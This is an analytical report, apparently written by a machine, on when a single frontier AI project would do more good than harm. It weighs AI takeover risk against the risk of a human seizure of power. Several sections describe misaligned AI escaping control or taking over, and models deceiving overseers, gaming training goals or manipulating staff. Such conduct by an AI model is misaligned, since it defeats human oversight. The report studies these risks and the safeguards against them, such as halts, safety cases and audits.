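# Break-even probabilities for a single national or international frontier AI project

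## What a single AI project would be, and what it would replace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single frontier AI project would be one organisation with a legal or practical monopoly on building them, in one country, a coalition of countries or the whole world. Several companies now compete to build these models. The think tank Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also build frontier models. Supporters of a single project think this competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, which could lead to AI systems beyond human control. Critics answer that a monopoly would give a few people power that nobody could take back.

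A project that reduces the first danger may well increase the second, so the dispute is partly about the size of each effect. How high must the risk of losing control to AI be without the project for the project to do more good than harm? Do supporters' and critics' published estimates fall on opposite sides of that level?

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The congressional commission that recommended an American AGI programme in 2024 required AGI to cover every cognitive domain. Anyone drafting a law that reserves AGI for one organisation would have to decide where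 AGI begins, and AI will probably reach "most tasks" before "all tasks". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of field mice.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that follows when AI does the research that improves AI. AI systems speed up AI engineering, which produces better systems that speed it up further, and a similar loop can run through chip design and manufacturing. Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents arguably show the early stages already. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, define a related term, "recursive self-improvement", as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. Some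 of the people they follow expect this as early as the summer of 2027. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close, which makes racing more tempting and a monopoly more dangerous.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems take lasting control from humanity. In a human seizure of power, a person or small group uses AI to gain control that others cannot reverse, and the AI may work exactly as its operators wish. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that the superintelligence might itself end up at the top if it escaped control.

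### Three forms, and some things that only resemble them

The most familiar version is a national project, in which a government merges its country's leading laboratories, by purchase, contract or law, and puts their researchers, chips and models under one management. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Such a merger would end the race within the country but not the race with foreign laboratories. An American project would still compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and might provoke the Chinese government into a merger of its own. Rendall and colleagues count war and defeat by a rival, as well as loss of control, among the dangers of a race, and a national monopoly would not obviously reduce the risk of either war or defeat.

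A coalition of governments could hold the monopoly jointly. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores this option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) and favours a US-led body modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought also considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having decided to create one. It sees this as a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies, with explicitly temporary arrangements and credible reassurances for countries outside it.

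The broadest form is a UN-led body that includes both the United States and China. If it worked, no state would remain outside to race against. It would also be the most demanding form for its members, because each great power would have to give other countries a say over a technology it regards as decisive, and inspectors would have to be able to find secret work. Nobody has run anything like it. The closest thing to a precedent in the Forethought series is a case study of how states negotiated the UN Charter, which is about founding an institution and has little to do with running a laboratory.

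Monopolies also vary in what they cover. Proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. One of the Forethought notes recommends restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while developers outside the project keep improving useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether engineers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones. If they can, a project could hold a monopoly over the intelligence explosion and leave much of the AI industry unrestricted.

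Under a single AI project, only one organisation may build the most advanced systems. Three other policies are often given the same names but do not limit development to one organisation. Regulation sets rules for developers, public funding gives them money, and a safety research centre studies how to make AI reliable while companies go on building it. "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, can mean a shared research centre or the only place where anyone may train a frontier model, and only the second would be a single project.

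Officials have likened the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Federal agencies are spreading more than $5 billion over 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Huxiu counts 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by non-profit organisations, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Despite the comparison, the programme is not a single AI project in the sense used here, because it funds the use of AI in research and gives nobody an exclusive right to build AGI.

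### Why the alternative matters

Judging a single project requires specifying the comparator, which is what would happen without the project. The comparator could be an unregulated race, regulated competition in which several developers keep working under enforced safety rules, or a verified slowdown in which governments agree to limit development and check one another's compliance.

Some invented numbers show how the same project could be better than one alternative and worse than another. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% in an unregulated race, 6% under well-regulated competition and 10% under a single project, and that the project raises the chance of a human seizure of power by 5 percentage points compared with either alternative. Compared with the race, the project lowers takeover risk by 10 points and raises seizure risk by 5, which is an improvement if the two outcomes are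 about equally bad. Compared with regulated competition, it raises takeover risk by 4 points and seizure risk by 5, so it is worse regardless of which outcome is considered more harmful.

Two people can agree about everything a single project would do and still disagree about whether to build one, because one expects a race without it and the other expects competent regulation. The decision depends on how much takeover risk the project removes, how much seizure risk it adds, and how bad a seizure is relative to a takeover. The first two depend on the alternative to the project. That alternative has to be forecast, because a merger or treaty would take time and the world that would have developed in the meantime may not look much like today's.

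### From a 2024 recommendation to late 2026

The idea entered American policy through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. On 19 November 2024, the Commission published 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

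The Commission's plan was looser than its name suggested. It stressed partnerships between government and business and offered no specific investment strategy, Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. Leading AI companies were to receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, which would have sped up several companies rather than created a monopoly. The Commission also wanted to win a race, whereas people who support a single project on safety grounds want to end one. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Martina and Tong that China was racing towards AGI and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power.

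By late 2026, the US government had influence over when companies release their models. This influence began with Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic announced in April. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary framework. Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" after a classified assessment of its cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

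Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making such vetting permanent, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE. The administration cleared the model for broad release in early July.

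The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system that lacks explicit authority from Congress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also called it involuntary licensing in practice, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

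The Center for American Progress worries that a president could, for example, secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to new models before an election, and leave out its Democratic counterpart. This is a smaller version of the fear about a single project, and it arises while several companies are still competing. The comparator therefore already includes some risk that a few people will use AI to entrench themselves, and a fair comparison counts only the added risk against a single project.

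In October Trump also appointed four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others but has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk had signed a one-page safety accord with the president; Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline.

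Calls for public ownership grew over the same months. In June Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% stake, as Masnick (2026) noted in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, which attacks Republicans for embracing nationalisation. There was also free-market opposition from Adam Thierer, who argued in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth.

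In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman went much further than minority stakes. He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be left to hold, and cited the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Three days later, after readers took the column for a bailout plan, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation.

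Ownership and monopoly are separate. A government could own three laboratories and let them keep competing, or it could license one private company as the only lawful builder of frontier AI. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not stop Anthropic and Google from building frontier AI. Even full nationalisation would create a single project only if the government then merged the laboratories and stopped anyone else from starting a new one.

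No single national or international frontier AI project exists as of early December 2026. The proposals closest to becoming law would keep several separate developers and regulate them. In November California unveiled plans that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, Hashim and colleagues report, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that now treats recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. If measures like these pass and work, a single American project would have to improve on regulated competition, which is harder than improving on an unregulated race.

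## How the break-even point is calculated

A single project would lower the risk of one disaster and raise the risk of another, so comparing the two effects requires a common unit. An AI takeover counts as a loss of 1, a future with neither disaster as a loss of 0, and a human seizure of power as a loss of r, the relative loss. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is half as bad as an AI takeover sets r at 0.5, and someone who thinks it is worse sets r above 1.

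Let t be the risk of AI takeover under the comparator. The removable share, f, is the fraction of that risk that disappears if a single project replaces the comparator. Takeover risk then falls from t to (1 − f) × t, which is a drop of f × t. The added seizure risk, a, is the number of percentage points by which the project raises the chance of a human seizure of power, and the expected loss from it is r × a. The project does more good than harm when

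f × t > r × a

Dividing both sides by f gives the break-even takeover risk:

t = r × a / f

The project is worth having only if the takeover risk without it is higher than the break-even point.

The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a project removes 30% of takeover risk and adds 5 points to seizure risk, and that the two disasters are equally bad. The break-even takeover risk is 5 / 0.3, or 16.7%. At a takeover risk of 20%, the project removes 6 points and adds 5, which is a small net gain. At 10%, it removes only 3 points and still adds 5. If a seizure is half as bad as a takeover, the threshold drops to 8.3%, and if it is one and a half times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. The share of takeover risk removed matters just as much. A project that removes only 10% of it breaks even at 50% if the two disasters are equally bad.

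Break-even takeover risk when a project adds 5 points to seizure risk (illustrative):

| Share of takeover risk removed (f) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Zero or negative | none | none | none |

The bottom row has no threshold because a project with f = 0 adds seizure risk without making takeover less likely, and a project with negative f makes takeover more likely as well. No level of takeover risk can justify either project as a way to reduce that risk. A positive f can also be too small. With f = 4%, a = 5 points and r = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 125%, which is higher than any possible risk.

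A reader who has a firm view about takeover risk but none about f can use the formula to solve for f. With t = 10%, a = 5 points and r = 1, the project has to remove more than half of all takeover risk to be worthwhile. Someone designing a project can instead solve for a. In the main example, better checks and balances that cut the added seizure risk from 5 points to 2 would lower the threshold from 16.7% to 6.7%.

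### The same formula in medicine

Researchers who study medical decisions have long known this calculation, but practising doctors do not widely use it. An anticoagulant prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, so it helps patients at high risk of a clot and harms those at low risk. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the risk above which a patient should take such a drug. This threshold is the harm from treatment (a), multiplied by how bad that harm is relative to the disease (r), and divided by the share of the disease risk that the treatment removes (f). The paper revises an older model by Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it is better than leaving it alone.

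*Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power of clinical trial subgroup analysis* describes a hypothetical drug that halves a patient's five-year risk of the events it targets but causes three serious complications a year for every 1,000 people who take it. The risk of a complication is therefore 1.5% over five years. Since the drug removes half of a patient's original risk, the break-even point is an original risk of 3% (1.5% divided by 0.5). Patients whose risk is below 3% are better off without the drug.

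Like the medical model of Djulbegovic and colleagues, which assumes that a treatment removes the same share of risk from patients at low and high risk, this calculation assumes that f does not vary with t. Doctors can check the assumption in trials, but nobody can run trials of AI monopolies, and there is some reason to expect f to vary. A few extra months of careful work might remove most of the remaining danger if AI systems turn out to be easy to control, but might achieve little if they turn out to be very hard to control.

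This matters when someone is unsure which of those worlds we live in. Suppose there is an even chance that takeover risk is 10% and a project would remove half of it, or that takeover risk is 50% and the project would remove a tenth of it. The project removes 5 percentage points of risk either way. But takeover risk and the removable share both average 30%, and multiplying those averages gives 9 points, nearly twice the true figure. If a = 5 points and r = 1, the project only breaks even, although the averages make it look clearly worthwhile. It is safer to estimate f × t for each possible world and then average the results.

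### Changes in risk, not totals

The formula uses the amounts by which a single project would change the risks of AI takeover and dictatorship, not the full size of either risk. The easiest mistake is to conclude that a single project must be worth it because takeover is more likely than dictatorship, or more terrible.

Suppose that under regulated competition the chance of an AI takeover is 20% and the chance of a human seizure of power is 5%, and that the two are equally bad. Although takeover is four times as likely as seizure, a single project can still make things worse. If it cuts takeover risk by a tenth, to 18%, but raises seizure risk to 9%, the combined risk rises from 25% to 27%. Dividing the 4-point increase in seizure risk by 0.1, the fraction of takeover risk removed, gives a break-even takeover risk of 40%, twice the 20% assumed here.

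A single project can lower total risk even when seizure risk is larger than takeover risk, which critics of such a project can overlook. If seizure risk is 20% and takeover risk is 10%, a project that halves takeover risk and adds 2 points to seizure risk lowers the total from 30% to 27%. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger adds less seizure risk if power would become heavily concentrated even with several projects.

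The added risk could even be negative. A footnote in the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* describes a case in which competing American companies would get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, whereas merging them would slow them enough for China to keep some power. Its authors give this case little weight. If it happened and the project also reduced takeover risk, the project would be better on both counts and there would be no threshold to calculate.

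### When a takeover rules out a seizure

The simple formula adds the two risks together as though they were unrelated, but people can use AI to seize power only if they control it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a catastrophe from human misuse of AGI seems to depend on the AGI being sufficiently aligned. Statisticians call outcomes competing risks when either one rules out the other. The standard example in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* is a cancer patient who may relapse or die from the treatment.

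A more careful formula therefore counts seizure risk only in futures without an AI takeover. Let kM be the chance of a human seizure of power with several projects, given that no takeover happens, and let kS be the same chance with a single project. The break-even point is the value of t at which

(1 − (1 − f)t)(1 − r·kS) = (1 − t)(1 − r·kM)

The left side is the expected value of the future with a single project. This is the value of a future without an AI takeover, minus the expected loss from a human seizure of power, all multiplied by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. The right side is the same calculation for several projects.

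Take kM = 10%, kS = 15%, r = 1 and f = 30%. The equation becomes

(1 − 0.7t) × 0.85 = (1 − t) × 0.9

Multiplying out gives 0.85 − 0.595t = 0.9 − 0.9t, so 0.305t = 0.05 and t is about 16.4%. This is very close to the 16.7% from the simple formula, but the two results differ more when the removable share is small.

Break-even takeover risk with r = 1 (illustrative):

| Share of takeover risk removed (f) | Simple formula, a = 5 points | Competing risks, kM = 10% and kS = 15% |
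|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 37% |
| 4% | none (125%) | 59.5% |

Rearranging the equation shows why. A single project is better when

f × t × (1 − r·kS) > (1 − t) × r × (kS − kM)

The left side is the gain from takeovers that the project prevents. It is slightly smaller than in the simple formula, because a world that escapes a takeover can still end in dictatorship. The right side is the extra seizure risk in worlds that would have avoided a takeover anyway. As t rises, there are fewer such worlds, so this risk counts for less.

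With a takeover risk of 80% and the inputs of the main example, 20% of futures would have stayed under human control without the project. The project raises the risk of a seizure of power in those futures by 5 percentage points, which is a loss of 1 point overall. It also prevents a takeover in another 24% of futures. Some of these still end in a seizure of power, but when r = 1 that is no worse than a takeover, and the rest are a gain of 20.4 points. At a takeover risk of 10%, the gain is about 2.6 points and the loss is 4.5, so the project is harmful.

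A reader commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* made the same argument without numbers. The reader thought the paper's case against centralisation depended entirely on a low probability of AI takeover, since concentrated power is a worry only if humans hold it. A co-author replied that even if takeover were much more likely, it would be unclear whether centralisation was good, because it might intensify the race with China and because races among Western companies might do little harm.

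The reader is right that high takeover risk makes a project much easier to justify. At t = 80%, with kM = 10%, kS = 15% and r = 1, the project has to remove only about 1.5% of takeover risk to break even. The author's reply is strongest if a merger would make takeover more likely, because f is then negative and the project can't be justified at any level of takeover risk. If the merger did less good than its supporters hope, it would probably still be justified when takeover risk is very high.

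People tend to judge problems like this badly. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked American participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes, so as to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. The value of reducing one risk therefore depended on the others. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both by more than raising the 40% to 80% does. Participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to projects against the catastrophes that humanity was least likely to survive. Presenting the numbers differently did not fix this.

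Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers the total risk under each complete plan, so that they don't have to weigh individual measures against each other. With a takeover risk of 20% and the same inputs as before, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 72% with several projects and 73.1% with one. The single project is better by about one percentage point, but a small error in any input could reverse this.

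The competing-risks version also has weaknesses. It assumes that kS is independent of f, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to doubt this: many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. If a project prevented takeovers by making AI more obedient, its leaders could also use that AI more effectively to seize power. If that raised kS from 15% to 20%, the threshold in the main example would rise from 16.4% to 29.4%. An AI takeover could also follow a seizure of power, since a dictator who relies on superintelligence could still lose control of it. Such cases should count as takeovers, and leaving them out makes f look larger than it is.

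### What the formula leaves out

A single project would affect more than takeover and seizure. It could change the chance that someone steals a dangerous model, the chance of war, which country leads, and how soon people get the benefits of advanced AI. Medicine again supplies the method. In *When should an effective treatment be used?* (Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, 2001), each side effect enters the calculation as its probability multiplied by how bad it is relative to the disease, and the results are added together. Applied to a single project, this gives

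t = (r × a + other net losses) / f

where a benefit counts as a negative loss. With f = 30%, every point of net loss raises the threshold by 3.3 points. With f = 10%, it raises the threshold by 10 points, so omissions matter most when a project removes little takeover risk.

Theft is an example of how this works. Another reader in the same forum discussion supposed that attackers would have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. Against three companies, they would have to divide their efforts and might have a 33% chance with each, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one theft. The reader said these numbers were made up. Suppose that one theft in twenty leads to a catastrophe as bad as an AI takeover, for example because terrorists get help with a biological weapon. The single project's 20-point lower chance of theft then reduces the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 percentage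 point, which lowers the threshold in the main example from 16.7% to 13.3%.

The risk of theft could just as well go up. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, which might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A government determined to beat China might also expand the project well beyond the size of the companies it replaced. In the forum discussion, one author imagines a project with 1,000 employees replacing three laboratories with 100 each, and any of the 1,000 could be careless or a spy. If theft became 20 points more likely instead of 20 points less, the threshold would be 20%.

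The risk of war affects the threshold in the same way. Forethought mentions that China might respond to an American merger by trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If a merger raised the chance of a major war by 2 percentage points, and such a war were a quarter as bad as a takeover, the threshold would rise to 18.3%. A project that included China might lower the chance of war, and with it the threshold.

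Which country leads is harder to fit into the calculation. If a foreign leader won the race and gained control that nobody could reverse, that would already be a human seizure of power, so it should be counted in *a*. A national project that raised the chance of a dictatorship at home by 7 points and lowered the chance of one imposed from abroad by 2 would have *a* = 5 points. Only the milder advantages of leading, such as influence over trade or international rules, need a separate term.

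People's values differ most on delay. A project might be slower than private companies because of bureaucracy and weaker incentives to innovate, or faster because it would pool all their chips. If it were slower, people would wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes, and some would die in the meantime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race, acknowledges that the benefits of AGI are a reason to develop it quickly. Someone who cares mostly about the long-term future might count a few years' delay as a loss of 0.1 points, which would barely change the threshold. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might count it as a loss of 3 points, which would raise the threshold to 26.7%.

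These additions risk double counting, a problem that Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn about in medicine. If stolen models narrow the American lead and this makes American developers hurry, the resulting takeover risk already belongs in f. The separate term for theft should cover only harms that theft causes in other ways, such as through terrorism.

### Published models of related choices

No published model appears to calculate the threshold at which society should replace rival frontier AI projects with a single one. Several recent papers calculate thresholds for related choices, but most of those concern when rivals will race.

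*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who each decide when to deploy AGI. Whoever goes first gains a larger share of the rewards, but a catastrophe would hurt both equally. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same for the leader and the follower, and it cancels out when each developer decides whether to go first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not delay deployment. It would matter a great deal to society as a whole, because a takeover ten times worse makes r ten times smaller and proportionally lowers the break-even risk for a single project.

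In other models, the alternatives to a monopoly are less bleak. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest at a level of catastrophic risk that depends on the gap between their capabilities. In some cases both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can either race or slow down until safety research catches up. When the danger is low enough, racing is an equilibrium, and two evenly matched firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. These results matter for the choice of comparator because if rivals would slow down anyway, t is lower and a single project has less risk to remove.

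The economist Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to estimating f. Gan compares three laboratories competing for commercial leadership with the same laboratories under a common rule that limits their speed. When the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest for leadership closes 69% of the gap in risk between the two arrangements. This is a share of the gap, not of the total risk. For example, if racing carried a 20% risk and the common rule 10% (invented figures), closing 69% of the gap would remove 6.9 percentage points of risk, and f would be about 35%. The share of the gap also depends on whether the contest or the gap's other cause is removed first, and it falls to 44% when Gan averages over both orders.

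Economists have also calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to have transformative AI at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that the answer depends heavily on people's aversion to risk. With fairly strong aversion, a benevolent planner would accept at most about a 0.0028% risk of immediate catastrophe, while with low aversion the planner would accept far more. The 0.0028% figure conflicts less with a break-even risk of 16.7% than it appears to, because it concerns whether to have transformative AI at all, while the break-even risk concerns whether to have a single project. Someone could consider a 5% risk of takeover intolerable, want all development to stop, and still think that a single project would do more harm than good at that level of risk.

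Forethought's paper on Western AGI projects addresses almost exactly this question, weighing takeover risk against the risk of concentrated power. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful on balance. It expresses doubt that takeover risk is high enough to reverse this conclusion, with the caveat "haven't modeled it out", and puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%. At a takeover risk of 10%, with a = 5 points and r = 1, a project would have to remove half of the risk to break even, and the paper does not expect centralisation to reduce it significantly. The conclusion fits the formula, but the paper gives no figures for f, a or r, so a reader who disagrees cannot tell which of the three to dispute.

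## The case for one project, national or international

The most optimistic supporters of a single project think it could reduce the risk of both AI takeover and a human seizure of power. They argue that if companies race to superintelligence, the winner may be a chief executive whom nobody can control, or a president who hurriedly took over the laboratories. A well-designed project might make both outcomes less likely. The added seizure risk, a, would then be negative, and the project would be the better choice at any level of takeover risk.

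### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The chapter is mostly a forecast that by 2027 or 2028 AI will matter so much to military power that the US government will take charge, whether or not anyone recommends it. In his forecast, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. But he argues that a government project would also be safer than leaving superintelligence to start-ups, though he admits there are no good options.

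He thinks the government probably wouldn't need to nationalise AI companies. It could work with them as the Defense Department works with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud providers. The companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, much as Boeing developed the 707 airliner from technology it had built for bombers.

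Aschenbrenner considers security almost a sufficient argument for a single project. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubts that any private company could protect its weights from a full effort by Chinese intelligence, because this would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, physically guarded data centres and extensive help from American intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and protect such a project, says that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory already. Neither claim shows that the laboratories have to merge, because the government could help guard three companies instead of one, although it would have more sites and people to watch.

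The argument for a merger is stronger when it comes to slowing down. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when the tests of the last model look ambiguous. Competing companies can't easily do this. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its nearest American rival (invented figures). If it pauses for more than a month, the rival overtakes it. A merged project could pause for almost nine months. Regulators could in principle order all the companies to pause together, but Aschenbrenner thinks regulation suits slower progress and would fail in an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week.

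Theft would undo this advantage, which is why he emphasizes security so heavily. Suppose a project that kept its lead would remove 30% of takeover risk, but there is an even chance that China steals the model weights and the lead disappears. On average, the project would then remove only 15% of the risk. With a = 5 points and r = 1, the break-even takeover risk doubles from 16.7% to 33.3%.

Aschenbrenner's remaining argument is about who would command superintelligence. He thinks the head of a private laboratory could plausibly overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the laboratory's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. The American military could already seize power, but he says courts, laws and habits, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, prevent this and have worked for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories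 collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but a weaker one for giving it to a president. Generals can stop a president by refusing illegal orders only while the president needs them, and the automation that lets a chief executive do without employees would also let a president do without soldiers and officials. Aschenbrenner does propose some safeguards. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and to avoid repeating that, he would involve Congress and have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He would also bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies, partly because they would check how the United States used its power. His precedent is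 the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons and not to use them against others without each other's consent.

Aschenbrenner is least sure whether the government would be competent. The early history of the atomic bomb isn't encouraging. After Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale programme began only in December. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, thought that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner concludes that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, so that officials have time to secure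 the laboratories and learn how to run them.

That time may be running out. Aschenbrenner now manages a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which had grown to $1.5 billion by 2025. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) describes his influence in Washington. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by 2030, but in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026 he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). If his new forecast is right, a project that started in 2028, the latest start he originally forecast, would begin as superintelligence arrived and have no time for the preparation he thought essential.

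Critics have pointed out that it is odd for Aschenbrenner, an admirer of free enterprise, to advocate a state project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes his plan as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. That description doesn't fit the defence contracts he had in mind very well. It better fits the proposal of Ackerman, who starts from the left and reaches a similar conclusion about weapons of mass destruction in private hands.

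### How a monopoly could be careful

A project with nine months to spare might still not use that time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules that would make an American government project more likely to slow down when it should. It takes no position on whether such a project should exist and mostly leaves the danger of concentrated power to others, so its proposals bear more on the removable share of takeover risk, f, than on a.

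Nobody knows how hard it will be to align systems smarter than people with their makers' goals. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project measure this from the start. Researchers would track how well they can stop models from deceiving their overseers or finding loopholes in their training goals. Alignment is probably easier than feared if the fixes keep working as models grow, and harder if the same problems keep coming back, in which case the project could stop before it built something it couldn't control. The measurements matter most if alignment is very hard, because the project would then need to know to stop for much longer than a few months.

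Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with a board of technical experts. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

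The board would have to approve four kinds of step: starting a large training run, moving on to the later stages of training, using the finished model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. Before each step, the engineers would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Approval would require a supermajority, so a divided board would mean a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for models much more capable than today's, and accepts that the project would therefore probably have to pause, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a single project in order to win a race.

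Two more teams would monitor the project from inside. An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, would look for weaknesses in the safety work. A separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who wanted to go ahead would not also be calculating the risk. The project would also limit how much it let AI speed up its own research. If AI made research 30 times faster, keeping up could take at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

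Congress could impose most of these rules on several competing companies. In Hastings-Woodhouse's view, a monopoly adds a single set of thresholds for pausing that no rival can undercut. Companies have published their own thresholds, but in 2024 Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. So f should include only the extra safety that comes from removing the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. If the alternative is regulated competition under similar, strictly enforced rules, f could be small.

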